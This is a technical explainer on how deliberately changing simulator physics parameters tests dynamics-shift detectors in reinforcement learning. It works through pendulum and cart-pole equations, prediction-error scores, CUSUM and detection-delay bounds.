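# Physics parameter changes as tests of dynamics-shift detection in reinforcement learning

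## Policies, simulators and detectors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more of a numerical reward. Real robots are slow and breakable, so engineers often train controllers in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move from physics parameters such as mass, friction, gravity, motor strength and link length. A controller that works well in the simulator can fail on a body whose parameters differ, such as a robot with a heavier load or on a slicker floor. Dynamics-shift detection methods are meant to raise an alarm when the dynamics change in this way. The most direct way to test one is to change a physics parameter deliberately and check whether the detector raises an alarm.

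### The decision process

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process (MDP). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write it as a tuple (S, A, r, f, μ₀): a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function r, a transition function f, and a distribution μ₀ that supplies starting states. At time step t the controller reads the state s(t) and picks an action a(t), and the transition function gives the next state:

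s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

If the dynamics are stochastic, a probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) replaces f. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history provides no further information about the next state.

A policy is the rule that picks an action from the state, and is now usually a neural network. The return is the total reward the policy collects in one full run, called an episode. Training algorithms maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1, but experimenters mostly report the plain sum. After training, the experimenter freezes the policy, so it maps states to actions in the same way whatever happens to the body.

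Physics parameters are part of f. The state of a simulated robot lists positions and velocities but usually not its mass. This omission is harmless while the mass stays constant, because a policy can adapt to its effect during training. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out that once such a hidden parameter changes, the environment becomes partially observable, because the state no longer contains everything that determines the next state. They also describe a way to formalize this, the contextual MDP, in which a variable c (such as a friction coefficient) selects one MDP from a family with the same states and actions.

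A policy's actions also affect the states it later encounters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, contrasts this with image classification, where a classifier's output normally doesn't affect its next input. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise treats sequential decision-making as the added difficulty that sets the field apart. If a motor weakens, the body recovers more slowly from a stumble, and the policy has to act from a less balanced state. The policy may also correct the error so well that nothing looks unusual.

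Experimenters can add sensor noise to a recording afterwards, but a recording cannot show what a heavier body would have done, because the policy would have reacted to each altered state. Mittag and colleagues therefore add most of their sensor faults to saved runs but apply their dynamics faults while the policy is acting.

### The test bodies

Most of the experiments use a few simulated bodies from public libraries, chiefly Gymnasium, an open-source collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. In the simplest, cart-pole, a cart on a frictionless track carries a hinged pole, and the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, every step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees,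 when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps in the current version. AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments*, which documents a benchmark with adjustable physics parameters, lists defaults of 9.8 for gravity, 1.0 for cart mass, 0.1 for pole mass and 10 for push force, with 0.02 seconds between updates, so a full 500-step episode lasts ten simulated seconds.

In the pendulum task, the policy must swing a single pole up from a random position and hold it upright. Acrobot has two links and a motor only at the joint between them. In EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of such tasks in parallel, both links start hanging down and the policy must swing the free end up. In LunarLander, the policy must land a small rocket on a pad. The state has eight values, which cover position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. The four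 actions are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine. The current version of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* accepts gravity and wind as arguments, which makes it easy to alter.

The harder bodies run in MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies in contact with their surroundings. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page describes Walker2d as a two-dimensional biped, HalfCheetah as a two-dimensional runner and Ant as a three-dimensional quadruped. Hopper has one leg, and its policy applies torques at the three hinges that connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot. Reacher is a two-dimensional arm that moves its tip to a target, and Pusher is a three-dimensional arm that moves an object to a goal. These bodies have longer state vectors than cart-pole. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page gives 11 values for Hopper, 17 for HalfCheetah and 27 for Ant, though an older version of Ant has 111 because it includes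 contact forces. Some studies use versions of these walkers in Bullet, another physics engine. The two engines handle contact differently, so returns and detection scores from one may not carry over to the other.

Every MuJoCo task in the set adds random noise to its starting state, and the classic tasks draw their starting states from a range. As a result, no two nominal episodes are the same, where "nominal" describes the unaltered training environment and behaviour in it. A detector has to distinguish a change in the physics from this ordinary variation, so it cannot simply compare a new run with a stored one.

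### Changed sensors and changed physics

A policy can fail because its observations change or because the environment's dynamics do, and the literature has not always distinguished the two. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) defines the two cases in terms of the MDP. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a robot's camera lens, changes the policy's observations but not the transition function. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function itself, P(s′ | s, a), and the paper's example is a change in gravity. Changes to physics parameters are therefore semantic anomalies. Everything that follows concerns these changes, which are more plainly called dynamics shifts.

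*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) defines its task as detecting when the dynamics of a process differ from those in training ("out-of-distribution" is the general term for data unlike the training data). However, Haider and colleagues (2023) note that its benchmark produces anomalies only by adding noise to observations. A high score on the benchmark is therefore good evidence that a detector can catch faulty sensors, but little evidence that it can catch a physical change such as a heavier leg.

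A policy may reach states it never visited in training even when the dynamics f have not changed, and a detector that uses only states can then raise a false alarm. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) avoids this by defining anomalies in terms of transitions. A step is anomalous when the probability of the next state, given the current state and action, has changed.

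### Why an alarm is wanted

A policy network returns an action for any input, even one far from anything in its training, without warning that the action may be worthless. A detector's alarm provides that warning, and a fallback can then take over. Haider and colleagues (2023) suggest a human operator, and Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the roadside. In some tasks, stopping is enough. The designer has to choose the fallback separately because the detector doesn't indicate what to do after an alarm.

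In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that a monitor should not interfere when the environment has changed only slightly and the policy still does its job. Operators will soon switch off a detector that stops a working robot every few minutes. The measures below therefore count false alarms as well as hits.

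### Prediction error as an anomaly score

The most common way to look for a dynamics shift is to predict the next state and measure the residual, the gap between prediction and observation. The standard example is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), from a 2023 paper by Haider and colleagues. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks PEDM as the strongest baseline it tests among detectors that take the action into account.

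Preparation takes place entirely in the nominal environment. The experimenter runs the frozen policy, 50 episodes in the original work, and records every triple of state, action and next state. Nine tenths of these train five neural networks. Each network starts from different random weights and sees its own random resample of the recordings, and for every value in the state vector it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

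½ log σ² + (s − μ)² / 2σ²

where s is the value that actually came next. The first term penalises vagueness, and the second penalises error, more heavily when the network claimed to be precise. The variance accounts for randomness in the motion. Differences among the five networks account for what the limited data left undetermined.

In deployment the detector works one step at a time. It feeds the current state and the policy's action to all five networks and draws 200 possible next states from each, which makes 1,000 candidates. The policy's action then takes effect and the true next state s(t+1) arrives. For each candidate ŝ the detector computes the mean squared error over the d values of the state vector, and the smallest of these errors is the anomaly score:

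A(t) = min over all ŝ of (1/d) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ(t+1))²

Suppose a state has a single value and the three candidates are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. If the observed value is 0.13, the squared errors are 0.0009, 0.0001 and 0.0004, and the score is the smallest, 0.0001. If a lighter body moves further and the observed value is 0.30, the best candidate misses by 0.15 and the score rises to 0.0225. Mittag and colleagues sum the squared errors over the state vector, whereas the original method averages them. This multiplies every score by the vector's length, d, and leaves their order unchanged.

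Because the detector takes the minimum, one good prediction is enough for it to classify a step as nominal. Haider and colleagues also tried the maximum, median and mean, and found that the minimum worked best. They acknowledge that, in theory, a large enough set of candidate predictions would include one close to any observation, shifted or not, but they did not see this happen with about 200 candidates per network.

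A detector needs the action as an input. If a cart becomes heavier, the policy's corrections may keep it within positions and speeds that were common in training, but each push moves it less than before. Danesh and Fern used a recurrent network that forecasts from past states alone, so it cannot compare a change in state with the action that produced it.

Other detectors use a window of recent states instead of a dynamics model. DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, computes statistics such as peaks, extremes and autocorrelation over the last ten states and scores how unusual they are with a set of random decision trees. *DEEDEE* (2025) also works from extracted features, chiefly to avoid training a dynamics model.

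### Three measures and a running sum

Experimenters usually start the shift partway through an episode, at a step called the onset, and keep it until the end. Steps before the onset count as nominal and steps after it as shifted. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen nominal one. Suppose the nominal scores are 1, 2 and 4 and the shifted scores are 3 and 5. The shifted score is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

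Shifted steps always come late in the episode, so AUROC can be misleadingly high if a detector's scores rise with time for other reasons. Mittag and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score after the shift begins with the score at the same time step of a clean run from the same random seed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* cites a detector whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under such matching, mainly because its scores drifted within episodes.

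AUROC does not set the threshold for raising an alarm. Once a threshold is chosen, a detector can also be judged by its false alarm rate, the share of nominal steps or nominal episodes on which it raises an alarm. The choice between steps and episodes makes a large difference. If steps were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per step would give an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode. Neighbouring scores are correlated, which lowers the figure, but an operator still can't learn much from a per-step rate about how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. PEDM's simplest threshold is the highest score on held-out nominal data. This threshold rises as the held-out set grows, and Haider and colleagues found it much too lenient towards shifted steps on HalfCheetah, which has 1,000-step episodes.

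Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of a shift to the first alarm. A missed shift has no alarm, so Nasvytis and colleagues set its delay to the maximum episode length. An average delay of 100 in 200-step episodes could therefore mean that the detector always took 100 steps, or that it caught half the shifts immediately and missed the rest.

A threshold on single steps wastes information when a shift raises every score a little. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for this situation. It adds up the excess of each score over its nominal average m:

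C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + A(t) − m − k), with C(0) = 0

The alarm comes when C(t) passes a threshold h. The slack k is a small allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero under nominal conditions; without it, random ups and downs can carry the sum a long way in a long episode. The maximum with zero stops a quiet stretch from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. Take m = 1.0, k = 0.2 and h = 1.5, with the onset at step 3:

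| Step | Score A(t) | A(t) − m − k | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The sum passes 1.5 at step 5, which gives a detection delay of two steps. If the highest recorded nominal score were 2.0, a single-step threshold at that value would not have triggered at any step.

Nasvytis and colleagues add CUSUM, without the slack term, to both DEXTER and PEDM. They set h by running the sum over held-out nominal episodes and choosing the value that only 1% of the episodes' peaks exceed, so the false alarm rate is per episode. In their printed algorithm, the sum during deployment resets to zero whenever it would become negative, but the sum during calibration does not. Resets can never lower the sum, so a detector built exactly as printed would raise false alarms somewhat more often than the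 1% target.

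## How each physics parameter changes the next state

Nearly every physics parameter affects the transition function. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) counted 145 adjustable settings across the environments of CARL, the benchmark whose cart-pole defaults appear above, and found that 99% of them influence the dynamics. The size of that influence varies from step to step because it depends on the body's state and the policy's action as well as on the parameter. For the simplest bodies, the equations are short enough to work out by hand.

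### The pendulum

The pendulum's state is the angle θ, measured from upright, and the angular velocity ω. The policy applies a torque u at each step. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum* implements one step as

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + [ (3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) u ] Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ω(t+1) Δt

with gravity g = 10, mass m = 1, rod length l = 1 and a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds. Benjamins and colleagues print an equivalent equation for the original Gym version. The first term in the brackets is gravity pulling the rod away from upright, and the second is the motor.

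Mass appears only in the motor term. The rod's resistance to turning and the pull of gravity both grow in proportion to mass, so mass cancels out of the gravity term. Doubling the mass therefore has the same effect on the motion as halving every motor torque. For example, at θ = 0.5 rad, ω = 0 and u = 1, the nominal update gives an angular velocity of 0.510 rad/s. Doubling the mass to m = 2 gives 0.435 rad/s, and so does keeping m = 1 with a motor that delivers half of each command. The two cases also match on every later step, because the policy receives the same states and issues the same commands.

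No recording of states and commanded actions, however long, can show whether the load has grown or the motor has weakened. PEDM's anomaly score would rise equally for both faults, which is enough for an alarm but not for identifying the cause. An engineer could distinguish them with a sensor that measures the delivered torque. If the policy applies no torque, the motor term is zero and neither fault has any effect.

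Making the rod 10% longer weakens the gravity term by 9% and the motor term by 17%. A pendulum of the original length with gravity at 9.09 and mass at 1.21 would move in exactly the same way. The motion depends on only two numbers, 3g/2l and 3/(ml²), so many combinations of gravity, mass, length and motor strength produce the same motion.

The effect of a parameter change on the next state depends as much on the current state as on which parameter changes. The table shows how much a 10% increase in gravity or mass changes ω after one step.

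| Situation | Gravity +10% (rad/s) | Mass +10% (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod horizontal, full torque of 2 | 0.075 | 0.027 |
| Tilt of 0.02 rad, holding torque of 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| Exactly upright, no torque | 0 | 0 |

Gymnasium's *Pendulum* gives its highest reward, zero, when the rod is upright with no velocity and no torque. A well-trained policy therefore moves the rod toward this state, where the next state is the same for every value of g, m and l. The rod starts at a random angle, so most of the evidence about gravity comes from the swing-up at the beginning of the 200-step episode. If the same shift begins after the rod is balanced, it affects the observed transitions much less.

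Limits in the simulator can also mask a change. PyTorch's code clips the torque at ±2 and the angular velocity at ±8. If the nominal and altered updates would both exceed 8, the next angular velocity is 8 either way. Lowering the torque limit from 2 to 1 also differs from halving every torque, because the lower limit has no effect when the policy outputs a torque between −1 and 1.

### One step of cart-pole

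Cart-pole has one more moving part. MTEnv, a library of variable control tasks, includes the equations in its cart-pole code. With F for the push, M for the total mass of cart and pole, m for the pole's mass and l for half the pole's length, each step computes

a = (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M

α = (g sin θ − a cos θ) / [ l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M) ]

ẍ = a − m l α cos θ / M

where α is the pole's angular acceleration and ẍ the cart's acceleration. The code then multiplies both accelerations by the time step and adds the results to the two velocities. The position and angle update from the old velocities, so a physics change appears only in the two velocities at first and reaches the other half of the state one step later.

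Suppose the cart and pole are momentarily at rest, the pole leans by 0.02 rad (about one degree), and the policy pushes towards the lean. With the defaults (g 9.8, cart 1.0, pole 0.1, half-length 0.5, force 10, step 0.02 s):

a = 10 / 1.1 = 9.091

α = (9.8 × 0.0200 − 9.091 × 0.9998) / [0.5 × (1.3333 − 0.0909)] = (0.196 − 9.089) / 0.621 = −14.32 rad/s²

Over 0.02 seconds the pole's angular velocity changes by −0.286 rad/s and the cart gains 0.195 m/s. Gravity supplies only 0.196 of the numerator, against 9.089 from the push. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 11, a shift of 12%, alters the new angular velocity by 0.0008 rad/s. A 10% stronger push alters it by 0.029, nearly 40 times as much. Repeating the calculation for a 10% increase in each parameter gives:

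| Parameter raised by 10% | Change in new angular velocity (rad/s) | Change in new cart velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | +0.0006 | −0.00003 |
| Pole mass | +0.0008 | −0.0005 |
| Pole half-length | +0.026 | 0 |
| Cart mass | +0.026 | −0.017 |
| Push force | −0.029 | +0.020 |

Pole mass has little effect on the next state because its two effects nearly cancel. A heavier pole raises the total mass, which slows the cart by about 0.9%, and lowers the pole's effective resistance to turning by about 0.7%. A longer pole and a heavier cart both slow the pole's rotation by 0.026 rad/s, so a detector given only the pole's state could not tell them apart on this step. The cart's velocity distinguishes them, since a heavier cart picks up less speed and a longer pole leaves the cart's velocity unchanged.

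Gravity has more effect at larger tilts, but even at the 12-degree limit, raising it to 11 changes the angular velocity by only 0.008 rad/s per step, less than a third of the effect of a 10% stronger push. Gymnasium starts every episode with the pole within 0.05 rad of vertical, and a good policy keeps it rocking gently from side to side. Extra gravity always pulls the pole away from vertical, so its effect reverses direction each time the pole crosses the middle and never builds up into a steady drift.

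Cart-pole has no action for doing nothing, so the policy pushes with full force on every step. A change in force or cart mass therefore affects the next state on every step, whether the policy is good or bad. However, as with the pendulum, some changes can't be told apart from the next states, because doubling both the cart's mass and the pole's mass has exactly the same effect as halving the push.

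### Jointed bodies and friction

For bodies such as Hopper and HalfCheetah the physics engine solves a larger version of the same problem. MuJoCo's *Computation*, part of the engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here v̇ is the vector of joint accelerations and M is the inertia matrix, which depends on the masses, the link lengths and the current pose. The vector c contains gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. The vector τ contains the motor torques plus passive forces such as joint springs and damping, and f contains the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into torques at the joints.

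Each parameter acts through its own term, which determines when a change in it affects the next state. A simple motor's force is a gain multiplied by the policy's command, so the effect of weakening the motor is proportional to the command. Damping force grows with speed, so changing the damping has no effect on a joint at rest. While the body is in the air, f is zero. Doubling every mass and moment of inertia then doubles both M and c, so the joints accelerate exactly as if τ had halved, which is the same ambiguity as in the pendulum.

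The friction coefficient μ affects the next state mainly when a contact slips. For a contact with normal force f₁ pressing the surfaces together and the same μ in both sideways directions, MuJoCo allows any sideways force up to μ f₁. If the foot needs less than that to stay in place, the floor supplies the amount needed and the value of μ has practically no effect. Suppose a foot presses down with 50 newtons and needs 20 newtons of sideways force to avoid slipping. At μ = 1.0 the limit is 50 newtons, and at μ = 0.5 it is 25, so the foot holds in both cases and the body moves almost identically. At μ = 0.3 the limit is 15 newtons, so the foot slides and the body loses a quarter of the sideways force it needed. Raising μ from 1.0 to 10 would have practically no effect, because the foot already holds at 1.0.

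A change in friction therefore matters only while a foot slides or is close to sliding. The policy sets the ratio of sideways to downward force, which determines how close the foot is to sliding. A modest loss of friction will affect a gait with hard, shallow push-offs but not a more upright one. According to the documentation, the coefficient can be understood as the slope at which a flat object begins to slip, so 1.0 corresponds to a 45-degree ramp and 0.5 to about 27 degrees.

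MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so surfaces can press into each other slightly, and in this model a body can begin to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. The documentation describes this effect as numerically small and physically reasonable for soft materials. The boundary between holding and sliding is therefore less sharp than the arithmetic above suggests. MuJoCo also has separate coefficients for twisting and rolling, which act only in contact types that include them, so editing the wrong coefficient can leave the physics unchanged.

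Dry friction inside a joint, which the documentation lists as friction loss, also acts as a threshold. It resists motion up to a fixed torque that does not depend on the load. Increasing it causes a slight loss of strength in a joint that the policy drives well past that torque, but may stop a joint that the policy drives gently.

### Link length

Changing a link's length alters several quantities at once. In the pendulum, a rod 10% longer has a 21% larger moment of inertia, because this quantity is ml²/3 for a uniform rod. Gravity's torque at a given angle grows by 10%, because the rod's centre is 10% further from the pivot. Dividing this torque by the moment of inertia gives the 9% weaker gravity term found above. The motor's torque does not depend on the rod's length, so its term falls by the full 17%.

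The pendulum's state contains only an angle and its rate of change, so the new position of the rod's tip isn't used in the calculation. On a walking body, though, the foot's position determines when contact starts. A shin that is 5 centimetres longer reaches the floor with the hip 5 centimetres higher, so contact starts earlier than it did in training. A dynamics model trained on the nominal body would predict another step of free flight at that moment, and the residual would jump. The longer shin also reduces the force that a given knee torque produces at the foot. A torque of 50 newton-metres produces 100 newtons at the end of a 0.5-metre shin and 91 at the end of a 0.55-metre one.

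If the simulator derives mass from volume and density, lengthening a link also makes it heavier, so a result reported under "length" combines the effects of both changes.

### Loud and quiet parameters

It helps to call a parameter loud if changing it moves the next state a long way on the steps a policy ordinarily takes, and quiet if it does not. Researchers who estimate physics parameters from recorded motion measure something very close to this with Fisher information, which captures how strongly the probability of the observed motion depends on a parameter. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) assumes that the next state is the simulator's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The Fisher information matrix of a run is then approximately

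F ≈ (1/σ²) Σ J(t)ᵀ J(t)

where J(t) now stands for the sensitivity of the next state to each parameter at step t. The Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, states that no unbiased estimate of the parameters can have a covariance smaller than the inverse of F. A parameter with little Fisher information is therefore hard to estimate from that run, whatever method the researcher uses.

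F squares the sensitivities, as PEDM's anomaly score squares prediction errors, and this widens the gaps in the cart-pole table. On that step, a given percentage change in gravity carries about 3,000 times less information than the same percentage change in force. The problem is worse for the pendulum's mass and motor strength because their sensitivities are exact opposites at every step, so F has no inverse and the data cannot determine the two separately.

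*Learning What Matters* (2026) calculated Fisher information for the physical parameters of 26 robots and found large differences, with the information sometimes concentrated in a few parameters. The equations above suggest which parameters should affect the next state most under a good policy. Changes in motor strength have a large effect wherever the policy works its motors hard, and so do changes in body mass, which resists the same forces. Changes in link length have a large effect on most bodies, especially those with feet. Friction changes have little effect until a foot is close to slipping, and damping changes have little effect in slow movement.

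The effect of changing gravity depends most on the task. When a body is balancing, the effect is small because a good policy keeps sin θ near zero. A poor policy that lets the pole swing widely would expose the change better. When a body is in flight, a 10% increase in gravity adds about 0.01 m/s to its downward velocity every hundredth of a second, whatever its pose, so the change should show clearly in LunarLander's descent or during a hopper's jump.

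### Experiments that bring out a change

The policy's behaviour determines which changes are visible, so a detector could control that behaviour. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) built such a detector in *GalilAI*. They warn that a policy can miss a shift if it never explores the part of the environment that changed. Their example is an aircraft that has learned to land in crosswinds and then loses an engine. A system that accounts only for wind would attribute the problem to wind and send more fuel to the engines, whereas an experienced pilot might yaw the aircraft from side to side to find out what was wrong.

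GalilAI is trained in many environments in which some parameters vary, such as the mass of a block, while others stay fixed, such as the health of the robot's motors. It differs slightly from the detectors described so far because it is meant to treat new values of the varied parameters as normal and raise an alarm only when a parameter that stayed fixed in training has changed. The paper's term for such a change is an out-of-task distribution.

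In the first of the method's two stages, the agent estimates the test environment and gathers the training environments that look most similar to it, which the paper calls the belief set. If a robot fails to lift a block, for example, the belief set will contain the training environments with heavy blocks. The block may be heavy, or a broken motor may make a light block seem heavy. This ambiguity is similar to the one in the pendulum.

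In the second stage, the agent searches for a sequence of actions that splits the motions from the belief set and the test environment into two well-separated clusters. The score for a sequence is the smallest distance between the clusters minus the largest distance within each one. If the test environment is alone in its cluster, GalilAI reports a shift. If the test environment only contains another heavy block, the block's motion should resemble that of the other heavy blocks, and no clean split should appear.

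Sontakke and colleagues ran GalilAI on a three-fingered robot that handles blocks and on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker in MuJoCo. They trained on a range of values for one parameter, then tested a range of values for another, with ten random seeds for each combination. On the three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no alarms in nominal environments. It detected every change in the robot's observation rate, but it detected changes in motor damping and block mass reliably only when the new value was far from the training value.

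The MuJoCo results follow the same pattern. Wind, which was absent in training, was fairly easy to detect, especially on HalfCheetah. Large changes in body mass were easy to detect, but detection was poor at 0.8 and 1.2 times the default mass on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Changes in gravity were the hardest to detect, and detection was weak for values near the nominal 9.8.

The behaviours the search produced are more informative than the scores. In each case, the agent moved into states where the parameter of interest mattered and the familiar one did not. To detect gravity regardless of mass, the agent fell freely, which works because falling speed does not depend on mass. To detect wind, it used its body as a sail. To detect its own mass regardless of floor friction, it did headstands and avoided moving sideways, so sliding friction had little effect.

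The paper compared its method with a baseline that trains one ensemble of probabilistic neural networks on the test environment and another on a training environment, then raises an alarm when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It reports that this baseline either missed many shifts or raised many false alarms. This is fairly weak evidence against residual-based detectors in general, because the baseline is simple and was designed by the same team. The sample is also small. Ten runs without a false alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false alarm rate as high as 26%, although the nominal condition covers several such groups of ten.

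GalilAI's larger drawbacks are practical. It must search for a revealing action sequence in the altered environment before the agent can decide whether the dynamics have changed. This is risky on a real robot that may have a broken motor, because the search can involve movements such as headstands. The experiments also alter the environment from the start, so they don't measure how quickly the method detects a change that begins partway through. Finally, no action sequence can distinguish changes with identical effects, such as doubling the pendulum's mass and halving its torque.

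The idea of choosing movements for what they reveal is older than GalilAI. Most of the related work is in system identification, where researchers estimate a simulator's parameters from a robot's motion. *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020) trains a separate exploration policy, estimates parameters such as mass and friction from the resulting motion, and gives them to the task policy. *ASID* (2024) trains its exploration policy to maximise Fisher information directly, so the robot seeks out states where the next state depends strongly on the unknown parameters.

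Friction affects the next state only during contact, so a robot that never touches an object learns nothing about its friction. *Exciting Contact Modes in Differentiable Simulations for Robot Learning* (2024) includes contact forces in the Fisher information. Compared with uniform random sampling, this reduced the error in the estimated parameters by about 97% in a block experiment and about 84% in a robot arm experiment.

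It is difficult to probe a legged robot's parameters without making it fall. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) notes that a policy trained only to maximise Fisher information may behave erratically. It instead keeps a walking controller that accepts commands, such as a target velocity, and searches for the command sequence that minimises the trace of F⁻¹, which is the sum of the lower bounds on the variances of the parameter estimates. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design* also leaves the trained policy unchanged and optimises its commands in simulation before running them on the target system.

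These methods are designed to make a simulator more accurate. Using one as a detector would require a rule for how far an estimate can drift from its nominal value before triggering an alarm. The methods use only ordinary commands, which would suit detection better than GalilAI's free-form search. A robot could turn sharply or change speed for a few seconds during normal work to reveal a worn motor or a slippery floor that steady walking would not.

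## Why a small shift can go unnoticed and still do harm

In a simulator without random noise, a detector with the exact equations of motion could detect a shift in one step by computing the next state and comparing it with the observed one. Any difference larger than rounding error would mean that the physics had changed. On the cart-pole step worked out above, 12% more gravity changes the angular velocity by only 0.0008 rad/s, but single-precision numbers can represent differences thousands of times smaller. The detector would miss only changes that don't affect the next state, such as lower friction under a foot that doesn't slip, and these do no harm as long as the motion stays the same.

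Real detectors have imperfect models and limited data. PEDM learns its model from 50 episodes, so its predictions are slightly wrong even on the nominal body. Physical robots also encounter gusts, uneven floors and slack in their gears. Some quantities that affect the next state, such as motor temperature, may be missing from the state vector, so their effects appear random. Model error, noise and hidden quantities all increase the spread of the nominal residuals, σ. Episode length limits how many residuals the detector can collect, for example to 200 on the pendulum and 1,000 on HalfCheetah.

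### The fastest possible alarm

Suppose the residual has mean 0 and spread σ under nominal physics, and that a shift moves its mean to δ without changing the spread. Each new residual favours one of the two cases. The log of the ratio of its probabilities under the shifted and nominal distributions measures how strongly, in units called nats. After the onset this quantity averages

D = δ² / 2σ²

per step, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Before the onset it averages −D. The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes in its account of the basics. Any change that alters the distribution of the residual therefore leaves evidence, and the problem is how long a detector needs to collect enough of it.

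Let γ be the average number of nominal steps between false alarms. The classical result is

delay ≈ ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to errors in text from language models. In its intuitive explanation, a detector allowed one false alarm per γ observations must gather ln γ nats before it stops, and each observation supplies D nats. With 3.5 nats per word fragment and γ = 100, the paper puts the minimum delay at about 1.3 fragments.

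*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the history of this result. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as γ grows very large, no detector can have a shorter worst-case delay than this, and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is the best rule for every γ, if its threshold is set to produce exactly that γ. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to observations that depend on one another, provided the average evidence per step settles to a constant. This extension matters for robots because their successive states are never independent.

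The formula is accurate only when γ is very large. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the equations for CUSUM's average delay numerically. The table compares their results for γ = 10,000 with the formula's values.

| Shift δ | Evidence per step D (nats) | ln γ / D (steps) | Computed delay (steps) |
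|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0σ | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5σ | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1σ | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01σ | 0.00005 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

For a shift of 0.1σ the formula overstates the delay threefold, enough to suggest wrongly that even the best detector would usually need longer than a 1,000-step episode. The formula assumes a threshold of ln γ, which is 9.2 nats. When each step carries so little evidence, the sum climbs slowly under nominal conditions too, and a threshold of 3.9 nats is enough to keep false alarms 10,000 steps apart. Moustakides and colleagues describe approximations by the statistician David Siegmund as fairly accurate for small shifts. In terms of a slightly adjusted threshold h, they are

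γD ≈ eʰ − h − 1

delay × D ≈ e⁻ʰ + h − 1

For δ = 0.1σ, γD is 50, so h is about 4.0. The delay is then 3.03 / 0.005, or 605 steps, which matches the computed value. At 0.01σ, the average delay is 5,637 steps, more than half the 10,000 steps the detector would take to raise an alarm with no shift, so an alarm is very weak evidence of a shift.

A better detection rule would not help much. Moustakides and colleagues also tested the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is optimal for a change that comes long after monitoring begins. In that situation, it takes 516 steps on average to detect a shift of 0.1σ, compared with 531 for CUSUM.

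The delay in a single run can also be far from the average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a sequence whose mean rises by 0.1σ at step 500. The change is too small to see, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 steps. By Siegmund's approximations, this threshold gives a false alarm about every 1,000 steps and an average delay of about 250, so the plotted run was lucky.

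### Short episodes and imperfect scores

A γ of 10,000 is lenient for a robot that works in 1,000-step episodes, because it allows a false alarm in up to about one nominal episode in ten. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) instead limits the probability of a false alarm within any given window, which suits episodes better than limiting the average time between alarms. If false alarms were spread evenly over time, a limit of 1% per 1,000-step episode would need a γ of about 100,000. The detection delay for a 0.1σ shift would then rise from 605 steps to roughly 1,000, so even an ideal detector would miss a large share of such shifts that began at the first step.

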